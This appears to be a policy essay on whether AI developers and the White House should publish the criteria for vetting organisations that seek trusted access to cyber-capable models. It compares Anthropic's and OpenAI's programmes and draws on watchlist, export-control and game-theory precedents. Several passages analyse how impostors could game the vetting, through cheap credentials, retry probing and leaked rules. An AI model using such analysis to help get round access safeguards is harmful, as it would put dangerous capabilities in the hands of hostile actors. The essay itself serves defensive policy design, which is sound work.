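On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. The next day the White House went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also mentions a variety of smaller companies, but a source told Fortune that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Companies that weren't invited did not know what it contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

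The executive order does not classify the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, a White House official acknowledged that unclassified materials existed but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The remark includes no security reason for choosing to withhold them. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid advice from outside experts, or something else.

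Parts of the framework leaked within two days. Fortune described rules for closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and a source told the magazine that the framework defined neither term clearly. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees would have limited use of them. These details do not show how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that by September that status might have been "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", yet companies did not understand how the programme worked.

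In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was still asking which models the administration's AI framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration was refusing to release information about it in early November, and no public version had appeared by early December.

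### Classified by order, withheld by choice

The order requires the benchmarking process to be secret, and Axios reads it as making the threshold for a covered model secret too. There are sensible reasons to hide a benchmark. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold and avoid review. The questions might also show foreign laboratories which skills the NSA fears most. But these reasons concern developers and rival states, not front companies posing as defenders, so they cannot justify hiding the partner criteria.

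Secrecy has drawbacks even for the benchmark. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers can do little to challenge a decision when the record is classified and the order defines no standard. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling the public. Mayer Brown suggests that once the Commerce Department knows which technical features worry it, it could publish them in an existing export-control category for newly restricted technology, so that every developer could see the threshold.

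The front-company argument applies only to the part of the framework that covers the selection of partners. An adversary gains almost nothing from learning how the government protects a developer's trade secrets, or that a review lasts up to 30 days, which the order already discloses. Even for partner selection, the argument justifies secrecy about the vetter's evidence and forgery checks much better than secrecy about the kind of organisation the government wants to admit.

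Settled criteria may also not exist. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the June approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico relayed by PYMNTS. Improvised decisions would be hard for an impostor to prepare for, but officials who improvise also have no consistent standard for catching one. Outsiders can't tell whether the officials are keeping a good rule secret or don't have one.

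### Terrorist watchlists

The same dispute has gone on longer over the American terrorist watchlist. After the attacks of September 2001, the government combined its lists of suspected terrorists into one database and used part of it to bar people from flights. For years it would neither confirm nor deny that a traveller was on the list, because officials feared that a group able to find out which members were listed would send the others. The government also kept its rules for listing people secret. In 2014 Attorney General Eric Holder made almost the same argument as the one about front companies, telling a federal court in Virginia under oath that disclosing the watchlisting guidance, though it was unclassified, would give adversaries a "clear roadmap".

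The public could test Holder's claim two months later, in July 2014, when the journalists Jeremy Scahill and Ryan Devereaux published the guidance, a 166-page document from 2013, in The Intercept. It called for "reasonable suspicion" before officials listed someone, but added that concrete facts were not necessary. It also let a single White House official move whole categories of people onto the lists that restrict flying. These passages would embarrass the government more than they would help a terrorist, who cannot control what an informant has told the FBI. Other pages were more useful to an adversary. They listed what officers should look for and copy when they met a listed person, including the contents of the traveller's pockets, so a careful reader could have carried less when travelling.

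Officials have not publicly tied any attack to the leak. This is only weak evidence that the leak was harmless, because a terrorist who used the guidance successfully would have had no reason to mention it. Leaked admission criteria for AI would also probably help an adversary more than the leaked listing criteria did. A watchlist picks out a few suspects and lets everyone else through, so a suspect can do little to qualify for removal, whereas an access programme admits only those who meet its conditions, and an impostor can work towards meeting them.

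American courts have accepted only some of this secrecy. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government had violated the rights of 13 people by keeping them off flights without telling them why or giving them a meaningful chance to respond. The government then began telling American citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the No Fly List, with an unclassified summary of the reasons where it thought it could give one. A federal appeals court upheld the new procedure in 2019 and printed the No Fly criteria in its opinion, though the underlying intelligence stayed secret. Another appeals court deferred more to the government in 2021, when it overturned a ruling that the wider watchlist was unconstitutional. An organisation refused access to an AI model would have a weaker claim than a traveller barred from flying, since nobody has an established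 right to early access.

Secrecy also hid a simple mistake. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. She sued, and the government fought the case for years, invoking state secrets. The agent learned of the error only in 2013. Correcting it would not have helped any terrorist. A secret access programme could turn away a hospital over an equally simple error, and the hospital would not know what to dispute.

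### The advantage of being known

Critics also object that secret vetting favours firms with connections. Stan pointed out, for example, that open-source developers largely missed the preview of the White House framework.

Defenders of secrecy can argue that a long relationship is hard to fake. If government analysts have worked with a power company through ten years of real attacks, they know things about it that a front company could not reproduce with a year-old registration and two references. Choosing familiar organisations may then be sound security practice, even if it looks like favouritism. Published criteria also favour some organisations, because they give an advantage to firms that can afford lawyers and certificates.

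A vetter's familiarity with an organisation is evidence about it only if the two have worked together. An invitation to the White House or a good lobbyist shows very little about whether a company will keep a model safe. A vetter that relies on relationships also has to look for defenders it doesn't know. For example, sector regulators and industry groups could nominate rural hospitals and local utilities without the vetter having to publish its forgery checks.

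Confidential oversight could reduce the remaining risk of favouritism. Inspectors general, judges and members of congressional intelligence committees already review secret programmes, and they could check the list of trusted partners against the criteria. But in August, the five senators who called for clear standards were still asking for basic information about the framework.

The August briefing was also a poor way to keep the rules from a capable adversary. Employees of many large companies heard them, and journalists had parts of them two days later. A foreign intelligence service could plausibly learn the rest from a source in one of those companies, which a rural hospital doesn't have.

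## Publishing the requirements but not the checks

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell applicants what they must have, but not most of how they check it. This partial disclosure can help legitimate applicants prepare without telling impostors which checks a forged document must pass, provided the programme can separate the two kinds of information. For example, a hospital with a genuine registration number needs to know that the reviewer will ask for it, but not which database the reviewer will consult. Knowing the database would help an impostor with a forged number.

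Partial disclosure keeps the vetter's checks private, which also settles a question that Garg and colleagues left open in their Aspen Digital paper. Anthropic and OpenAI both use partial disclosure, but Anthropic publishes much more about the qualifications it accepts.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program divides security work by how much harm it could do if misused. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, either as outside penetration testers or as a company's own "red team". Specialized Access allows similar attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks.

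Anthropic publishes the main conditions for each tier. Several concern multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires more than a password to log in, and API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach a model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
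| Security controls | MFA; new API keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant MFA, new API keys at least every seven days, company accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

From 15 December, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant MFA and prohibit long-lived API keys. Applicants declare, or "attest", that they have the controls. Anthropic can enforce some of them through its developer console, which keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply. It cannot enforce background checks this way, so for those it relies on the applicant's honesty or on checks it has not described.

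The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A company's own red team must show that the company runs a serious security programme, using any one of the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a recognised security certificate, or a scheme that has been paying outsiders to report flaws for at least 12 months. The company must name the team and its leader, give the team's approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It must also demonstrate skill through the testers' certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Government teams must meet the same requirements, except that they don't have to prove they have a security programme.

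A testing firm needs only one of four credentials in its own name:

- a listing as an organisation that can assign entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of security response teams
- a recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw
- an accreditation for security testing, such as CREST or the British government's CHECK scheme

A smaller firm with none of these must instead supply all four of the following: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two or more testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic warns all these applicants that matching a description does not guarantee approval.

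Anthropic publishes the least detail about its highest tier, Specialized Access. An organisation must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough by itself. Anthropic reviews every application "in depth in collaboration with the US government", but has not said what the government examines or whether it can veto an applicant. According to an October version of Anthropic's help page, Project Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models. Some of the organisations with the most access therefore got it through private selection, before these criteria existed.

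An applicant who asks for an upper tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues. Anthropic encourages rejected applicants with stronger evidence to reapply after the seven-day wait. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it offers no separate appeal.

The October page also gave five reasons why an organisation might not have access, which the current page leaves out. Three were fairly predictable: the organisation's main business was not defence, Anthropic could not confirm who it was, or it had applied for too high a tier. The other two were much more informative. Anthropic considered the organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the organisation to hand over access, and was more cautious about organisations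 that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A firm that sells mostly to police forces could have learned from the October page that its chances were poor, but if it relied on the current page, it could spend months collecting certificates without finding out. There may be a security reason for the deletion, since a front company could use the list to decide which customers to hide, but Anthropic has not given one.

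### What the published criteria demand

The length of Anthropic's list is a poor guide to how hard it is to satisfy, because some items require only a document, while others require money, elapsed time or confirmation from a third party.

Documents are the easiest kind of evidence to produce. They include a photo ID, a registration number, a description of the work and a promise that each test has permission. A redacted test report is also easy to produce, because the redaction usually removes the client's name, which a reviewer would need to verify the report.

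Other requirements cost money. A paid subscription is cheap, but the course and exam for OSCP, one of the certificates Anthropic accepts, cost well over $1,000 per person. An audit of a company's security can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A criminal group or an intelligence service could pay these sums more easily than many small utilities.

Few of the criteria require an applicant to wait. Two that do are the year-old registration and the reward scheme that must have run for 12 months. A newcomer cannot meet either one sooner, though it may be able to buy a company that already meets both.

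The strength of the remaining criteria depends on how carefully a third party checks. FIRST requires existing members to sponsor a newcomer. A CVE credit shows that someone accepted a report of a flaw, which is good evidence of skill but hardly any of honesty. Credits are also getting easier to earn as public AI models improve at finding flaws.

A testing firm needs only one of the four credentials, so it can choose whichever is easiest to get. Under the published rule, a three-week-old firm with a recent CVE credit does not need a year-old registration, though Anthropic may apply further checks. The waiting period applies only to firms without one of the other credentials, so it will sometimes delay an honest small business and miss a skilled impostor.

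### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI is most specific about the applicant's account. An individual applying for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, turn on Advanced Account Security and register a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. OpenAI names two models of key that do not qualify. It first gave individual users until 1 September to adopt the keys, and its current rules gave existing users until 1 October.

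These rules protect approved accounts from thieves, but they do little to show whether an account's owner is honest, since anyone can buy a security key. OpenAI gains nothing by hiding them, because users can't comply with a rule they haven't seen. The same is true of most of Anthropic's security controls. Much of what both companies publish therefore consists of instructions for users rather than tests of who they are.

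OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the application process for organisations. An administrator applies and may have to fill in an intake form. Persona, a company that verifies identities, may then email the organisation's contact to confirm the business. OpenAI then carries out "internal eligibility and suitability checks", which it does not describe, and announces its decision.

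OpenAI lists the broad factors it considers: identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. Unlike Anthropic, it has not published a list of acceptable credentials. A small testing firm can learn from Anthropic's rules that it needs a second certified tester, but it has no way to measure how much it could strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem.

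Only organisations can request access to Daybreak Red, which they do through their OpenAI account representative. They must enforce single sign-on, and a contract alone does not guarantee access. They need another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model. OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals have Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for one.

OpenAI tells applicants that Daybreak is not available in every region, but its troubleshooting page does not name the regions. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the company was tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. Naming those places and organisations would save applicants from wasting time on a hopeless application. A list of countries would also be little help to an adversary, since anyone planning a front company would already expect to register it in a friendly country.

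This falls somewhat short of the principles OpenAI announced in April. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company promised "clear, objective criteria and methods" so that it would not decide arbitrarily who gets access. It also wanted to automate more of the process. The rules on security keys are clear and objective. The suitability checks may be objective too, but applicants can't verify that.

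### The verification error in August

In August, some individual users lost their Daybreak Blue access because of an error at OpenAI. The company says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised, but it reviewed the new applications under its current requirements and did not guarantee that anyone would regain access.

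Users described the result in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. One person reported passing verification on 11 August and losing access on 19 August. A notice in the thread, apparently from OpenAI, attributed the problem to a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users". Several people then could not pass verification a second time, and some reported that the system blocked further attempts after three failures.

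A user in another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), had been approved for more than a month before losing access. Support staff confirmed that a technical issue had caused the loss and suggested reapplying. The new application failed, and support said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

These reports are unconfirmed and come from people who had a reason to complain, while those who regained access easily had less reason to post. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it removed. Its explanation also leaves two possibilities open. The original process may have approved people it should have refused, in which case some of the later rejections were correct, or the second round of verification may have been faulty and rejected people who qualified. Neither the users nor outsiders can tell which happened.

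The error message makes this worse because it tells users that either OpenAI could not verify their identity or their account is ineligible, without specifying which. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had completed Persona's identity check still got this message. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. The rule is defensible because a helpful support agent could coach an impostor through the process, but it also prevented people from finding out whether they had failed a check or run into a software fault.

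### The programmes compared

Neither company publishes a full list of its members, but many are publicly known. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 firms in its partner programme, among them Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare. Some members announce themselves because admission is good advertising. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* announces the security company's admission and presents what the company calls the first public map of how the industry uses the programme. A developer that wanted to hide its members would probably have to forbid them from announcing their admission.

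| What a programme can disclose | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria | Detailed for Defense and Red Team Access, brief for Specialized Access | Detailed for an individual's account, broad for organisations |
| Evidence accepted | Named certificates, registers and reports for each kind of Red Team applicant | Identity and business verification, with no list of accepted credentials |
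| Verification checks | Identity and business checks, but not the warning signs reviewers look for | Persona's role, but not the internal checks that follow |
| Names of those admitted | Some Glasswing partners, and members that announce themselves | At least 16 partner firms |
| Reasons for decisions | An email with the decision or a request for more information, with no promised explanation | Notice of a lapse in account security, but no details of a failed check |

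OpenAI uses a similar approach in biology. Its requirements for trusted access to biology research include a verifiable identity and institution, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI may ask for more documents. Anthropic treats the two fields separately, and its biology safeguards apply to everyone in the Cyber Verification Program, at every tier.

### Export controls

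Governments have combined public rules with private checks for decades. Export control, which De Mooy cited, is one example.

Export controls on advanced computer chips are one example. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded published limits on both computing performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Because the limits were public, Nvidia could openly design two products for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, with connections slow enough to comply. About a year later, the department responded by dropping the connection-speed test and rewriting the limits to cover both chips.

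A sale above the threshold needs a licence. The Commerce Department consults other departments, which can draw on classified intelligence about the buyer. The law generally keeps applications confidential. If Commerce intends to refuse a licence, it tells the exporter why, as far as national security allows, and gives the exporter 20 days to respond.

The precedent is weaker support for partial disclosure than it first appears, because anyone with the right equipment can measure a chip's performance, but no instrument can measure a security firm's honesty. Chip thresholds are a better precedent for deciding which AI models to restrict, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the government has chosen a classified threshold for that decision.

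The Commerce Department also publishes some of its warning signs for exporters, called "red flags." They include a customer with little business background, a buyer willing to pay cash for an expensive item, and a delivery company named as the final destination. Smugglers can read the list and avoid the obvious mistakes, but the department publishes it because thousands of private exporters have to check for suspicious orders themselves. A developer that reviews every application itself has less need to publish such signs.

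### Security clearances

Security clearances are a closer match, because they also decide whether to trust a particular person or company with something dangerous. The American criteria for people are public. Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in 2017, sets out 13 guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, debt, drug use and criminal conduct. Each explains the concern and lists which facts could count against an applicant and which could ease the concern. For example, unpaid debts count less against someone who fell into debt after losing a job and is repaying the money.

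The application form is public too, but the investigation is largely confidential. Investigators check records and interview employers, neighbours and acquaintances, and the government can protect the identity of a source who spoke in confidence. Applicants know roughly what investigators will ask about but not whom they will speak to or what those people will reveal.

Applicants rejected for a security clearance get much more than either AI developer promises. A 1995 executive order entitles them to a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and a chance to reply and appeal. For employees of defence contractors, the government also publishes many decisions with the names removed, so that later applicants can see how judges applied the guidelines. It does all this even though the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance.

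The clearance system can publish its criteria partly because it investigates applicants so thoroughly. A top-secret investigation often takes months and costs thousands of dollars, and lying on the form is a federal crime. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days. It cannot interview an applicant's neighbours in that time, and the threat of prosecution does little to deter a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the United States. The clearance system shows that public criteria can coexist with serious security, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so in a programme whose hidden checks are quick.

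### Objections from both sides

Those who favour secrecy can object that an impostor can learn from Anthropic's list exactly what to acquire and what to skip. For example, a firm with a CVE credit doesn't need the year-old registration. An applicant who fails can try again every seven days, or about 50 times a year, and may learn something from each request for more information. OpenAI's system seems stricter, if the forum users are right about the limit of three attempts. Such a limit would make probing harder, but it also shut out people whose trouble began with OpenAI's own error. A longer wait after each rejection, with a human review for anyone who reports a fault, would probably be a better compromise.

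Anthropic could shorten the list instead, for instance by asking for "evidence of professional competence" without naming the certificates. The impostor would then have to guess which certificates count, but so would the small testing firm. Large consultancies would be less affected, since they tend to have most of the certificates already.

Advocates of publication object that meeting the published criteria does not guarantee access. Both companies reserve the right to refuse someone who meets every stated condition, and neither promises to explain why. Publishing minimum requirements therefore leaves the developers with the power over the security industry that Axios described. It can also leave an honest applicant worse off than opaque vetting would, because the applicant may pay for certificates and an audit before failing an unpublished check.

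This objection is right about discretion, but the minimum requirements are more useful than it implies. An independent researcher can see at once that Red Team Access is closed to individuals, and a utility can see that it should apply for Defense Access. Publishing the conditions also lets outsiders criticise specific flaws, such as the odd treatment of new firms with a CVE credit, which they can't do with OpenAI's suitability checks.

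The clearance system offers a model for reducing the damage from hidden checks. A developer could tell a rejected applicant which kind of requirement it had failed, such as identity, competence, account security or the nature of its customers, without revealing which signal led to the rejection. OpenAI already does this when an account's security lapses, and a developer could use the five reasons Anthropic published in October as its list. An impostor would also learn from the answer, and "we could not confirm your identity" is a useful hint to a forger. A reason such as "your main customers are intelligence agencies" is safer to give, because a front company would have to replace its customers or invent new ones. An honest firm given the same reason could stop spending money on its application.

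## Whether knowing the rules helps an adversary pass

An impostor who has read the rules should find it easier to pass vetting than one who hasn't. The dispute is about how much easier, and whether the vetter can compensate in some other way. Cryptographers, lawyers, economists and computer scientists have all studied versions of this problem, mostly in other areas, such as ciphers, loans, speeding and airport security.

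### Kerckhoffs's principle

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key, a value that the sender and receiver share, stays secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this principle to "the enemy knows the system". Opponents of secrecy often cite it as "no security through obscurity", which omits the need to keep the key secret.

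*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a method. People can use different keys in different places and replace them often, so a stolen key does limited damage. And if a computer picks the key at random, cryptographers can calculate how much work it would take to guess it.

A vetting rule has neither advantage. Every applicant faces the same rule, so a single leak exposes it for all of them, and replacing it changes what every honest applicant has to show. No one can calculate how hard the rule is to guess, either. The vetter chose conditions that seemed sensible, and an adversary may well think of the same ones.

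A good cipher stays secure after its design is published because the key is still secret, but a weak criterion, such as a certificate that anyone can buy, may stop impostors only because they don't know it counts. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore doesn't prove that a vetter can safely publish its criteria. It is better read as a warning against depending on such a weak criterion, because the vetter may not notice when the secret gets out.

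Researchers at UC San Diego and elsewhere bought a surplus Secure 1000, an airport body scanner, on eBay and found blind spots in it. Officials had assessed the scanner in secret, and the researchers concluded that this had not made it able to withstand attackers who study it and adapt. Outside testers might have found the blind spots before airports began using the scanner.

The Princeton post allows for exceptions where secrecy is necessary. A navy can't encrypt a troopship, for example, so it has to hide the route. A vetter can replace a weak criterion with a stronger one, or check more carefully whether applicants meet it, instead of keeping the criterion secret.

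### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, wrote *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) to explain why programmers and soldiers disagree so sharply about secrecy. The paper sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
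|---|---|---|
| Attackers gain little | Public domain | Open source |
| Attackers gain a lot | Military | Information sharing |

In the open-source case, disclosure brings in people who can fix flaws, and attackers learn little they didn't already know. Moshirnia's *No Security Through Obscurity* quotes an 1853 reply to the fear that writing about locks would create burglars: rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". In the military case, the enemy learns where the traps are, but friendly troops gain nothing because they already knew.

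Eligibility criteria probably belong in Swire's information-sharing category, because both a water utility and a front company can use them. A vetter can't follow the natural policy for that category, which is to tell only the defenders, because it takes applications to find out who the defenders are. Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when no chain of command can put defences in place. Unlike an army, which can send secret orders to its bases, an AI developer has no secret channel to every utility and hospital. The checks behind the criteria are closer to Swire's military category, because honest applicants don't need to know them.

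Swire's other main point is that repeated attacks can reveal a hidden defense. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an early draft of the same theory, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but the next one walks around it, and anyone who survives can tell others where it is. The owner can respond by filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times. A trespasser can, however, walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists.

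Whether secrecy lasts depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt and how well they communicate (Swire 2004, *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*). An admission rule is therefore harder to keep secret than the monitoring of approved accounts. Applying usually takes little effort, every applicant gets an answer, and applicants can compare notes. Monitoring teaches attackers less, as long as the developer doesn't reveal what it noticed.

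The security specialist Adam Shostack objected that it is very hard to estimate how much attackers learn. He worried that a defender who guesses too low will assume an attack needs weeks of preparation when it doesn't (Shostack 2004, *Swire on Disclosure*). Swire agreed that the estimate is often difficult. A vetter has the same problem, because it can count the applications it rejected but can't see what the applicants learned from being rejected.

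### What a hidden rule costs an impostor

Suppose a vetter might plausibly check for ten signals that a security firm is genuine but requires only four, and each signal costs an impostor $5,000 to fake. If the vetter publishes the rule, the impostor can fake the four required signals for $20,000, whereas under a secret rule the impostor can guarantee passing by faking all ten for $50,000.

If retries are free, the impostor can save a little by adding signals one at a time, in random order, and reapplying after each one until the vetter approves. This takes 8.8 signals on average, or $44,000. In a random ordering, the four required signals divide the other six into five groups (before, between and after them) that average 1.2 signals each. The impostor can stop at the last required signal and so avoids only the final group, which leaves 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 signals.

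| The impostor's situation | Signals faked | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is public, or has leaked | 4 | $20,000 |
| The rule is hidden, but three of the four required signals are obvious; free retries | 7 on average | $35,000 |
| The rule is hidden; free retries | 8.8 on average | $44,000 |
| The rule is hidden; one attempt, with certainty of passing | 10 | $50,000 |

Secrecy more than doubles the impostor's cost in this example, but it adds at most $30,000, because an impostor can always fake every signal. Banning retries adds only $6,000 to the average cost of the fakes, although it may also delay the impostor. Secrecy adds less if some of the required signals are obvious, such as proof that the business exists.

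A leak removes the advantage of secrecy against everyone who hears of it. Suppose one impostor pays $44,000 to get in, then an insider leaks the rule and nine more get in for $20,000 each. The average is $22,400, barely above the cost of passing a public rule. The vetter can choose four new signals, as Swire's landowner digs new pits, but only if it learns of the leak.

An extra $24,000 or $30,000 would stop most hobbyists but make little difference to an intelligence service. It might send a criminal group elsewhere, though what criminals have actually paid is a better guide than a hypothetical price.

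The hidden rule can be much harsher on honest firms. A firm that has all ten signals but doesn't know which four count might document six at random. Only 15 of the 210 possible sets of four signals fall entirely within those six, so the firm passes with probability 15/210, or about 7%. If it documents eight signals, its chance rises to 70/210, or a third. Reviewers can reduce this loss by asking for missing documents, but an impostor can also learn something about the rule from each request.

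The vetter could instead ask every applicant for all ten signals and keep secret which four count. The honest firm would then pass, and an impostor who wanted to be sure of passing would still have to pay $50,000. This works well for a firm that has all ten, but a small firm with only the four that count might not apply, and those that do apply have more paperwork to prepare.

### Probing and the Carnival Booth

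Airline security is the best-known case of probing. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed CAPS, a system that compared passengers with a secret profile and selected a small percentage for closer inspection. In *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that terrorists could beat the profile without learning what was in it.

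The method relies on passengers knowing whether staff have searched them more closely. A terrorist group sends its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing dangerous, until it finds one who repeatedly gets through without a closer search. That person then carries out the attack.

Chakrabarti and Strauss compared CAPS with random selection. In their example, an airport can search 8% of passengers closely. Under CAPS, it chooses 6% by profile and 2% at random. If a group uses test flights to find a member the profile doesn't flag, that member faces only a 2% chance of a close search. If the airport chooses all 8% at random, the chance stays at 8% however many test flights the group makes.

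If a close search finds a weapon 75% of the time and ordinary screening finds one 25% of the time, random selection catches 29% of attackers. CAPS catches 26% once unlimited probing has made its profile useless. In a computer simulation with 7,000 attacks for each setting, CAPS caught a smaller share of attackers than random selection after an attacker had passed four test flights without being selected for a close search.

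The gap is only three percentage points and the detection rates were guesses, so the paper is weak evidence about how much less safe CAPS made flying. It is better evidence that a secret rule can lose its value without a leak, provided the profile stays fixed while the group tests it and the group has enough varied members. A vetter that changes its rule often is harder to probe, but honest applicants then have trouble preparing.

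Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, point out that probing can also discourage an attacker. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only with at least a 25% chance of success. The system has a 60% chance of selecting this person for a close search. The terrorist would have a 15% chance of getting through a close search and an 80% chance of getting through ordinary screening. Without a test flight, the overall chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so the terrorist attacks. With a test flight, there is a 60% chance that the terrorist discovers the selection and gives up, because 15% is below the 25% threshold. The chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

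This result offers only limited reassurance to an access programme. The terrorist in the example gives up because a real attempt would probably fail, but a rejected applicant for an AI model can often try again at little risk, and a group with several front companies can send another one. The result does suggest that a vetter should make sure failed attempts have serious consequences for impostors. Chakrabarti and Strauss make a related point about bag searches, which are hard to probe because terrorists can only find out whether staff would miss a bomb by bringing one, and a failed test ends in arrest.

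Both papers also conclude that the checks everybody faces matter more than clever selection of whom to search closely. In the Carnival Booth model, raising the success rate of ordinary screening from 25% to 40% increases the share of attackers caught under random selection from 29% to 42.8%. With the figures Martonosi and Barnett used, making both ordinary screening and close searches ten percentage points more effective stops 10 more attackers in every 100, while making the profile ten points better at spotting terrorists stops only 6.5 more. This is an argument for access programmes to fund a sound basic check of every applicant before funding a secret score.

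### Honest applicants who have to guess

Computer scientists study a more general version of this contest, called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a "Jury", which chooses a rule for sorting people, and a "Contestant", who sees the rule and can change how they appear, at a cost. The Jury anticipates this and picks a rule that still works after the Contestant adapts. For some kinds of cost, the paper gives efficient methods whose error comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

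Suppose firms that deserve access score at least 60 on some scale, access is worth $20,000 to any applicant, and each extra point costs $1,000 to fake. No firm will fake more than 20 points, so the vetter publishes a pass mark of 80. An undeserving firm with 59 points would have to spend $21,000 to pass, which is more than access is worth. Deserving firms that score below 80 can still pass, but they have to spend up to $20,000 to look better than they are.

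The vetter also has to know how much faking costs and how much access is worth to the adversary. An adversary willing to spend $40,000 could fake 40 points and pass easily, and nobody outside an intelligence service knows how much an adversary would spend. This is a serious weakness when the adversary may be a state.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) tests whether hiding the rule helps the vetter when applicants can estimate it from other people's results. It defines the "price of opacity" as the vetter's error rate when applicants must guess the rule, minus the error rate when they know it. If the difference is positive, the vetter makes fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

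In the model, hiding a rule never admits anyone the same rule would reject if it were public. An applicant who can't profitably meet the known rule can't meet it by guessing either. Secrecy can only turn more people away, so whether it helps depends on who they are. In the invented example, a deserving firm that guesses a pass mark of 75 will stop five points short and fail, while the firm with 59 points fails either way. But if many of the people who could meet the public rule are impostors, secrecy keeps some of them out, and the price of opacity can be negative.

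Ghalme and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data and a large set of loan requests. They found that secrecy could make the lender's predictions considerably less accurate, and that it could disproportionately harm borrowers with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from. A rural hospital that knows no approved organisations is in a similar position. The researchers also mention that volunteers in Germany tried to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, by collecting people's scores.

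The study is good evidence that a hidden rule can shut out people who deserve to pass, but weaker evidence that an access programme should publish its criteria, because the study's error rate counts every mistake equally. Honest applicants greatly outnumber hostile ones, so a vetter that minimises the number of mistakes will care mostly about honest applicants. A vetter that considers one hostile admission worse than 100 wrongful rejections could reasonably accept a large increase in errors from keeping its rule secret. Ghalme and colleagues also assume, in their main results, that the vetter designs its rule for applicants who know it. A vetter that can predict what applicants will guess about a hidden rule could choose a better rule.

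Hardt and colleagues wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because information may leak and outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its results.

### Criteria that still work in public

Some criteria work almost as well when everyone knows them. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only under fairly narrow conditions. The criterion must be a loose proxy for what the decision-maker cares about, applicants must be able to change how they measure against it and find the change worthwhile, and the change must lead to a wrong decision.

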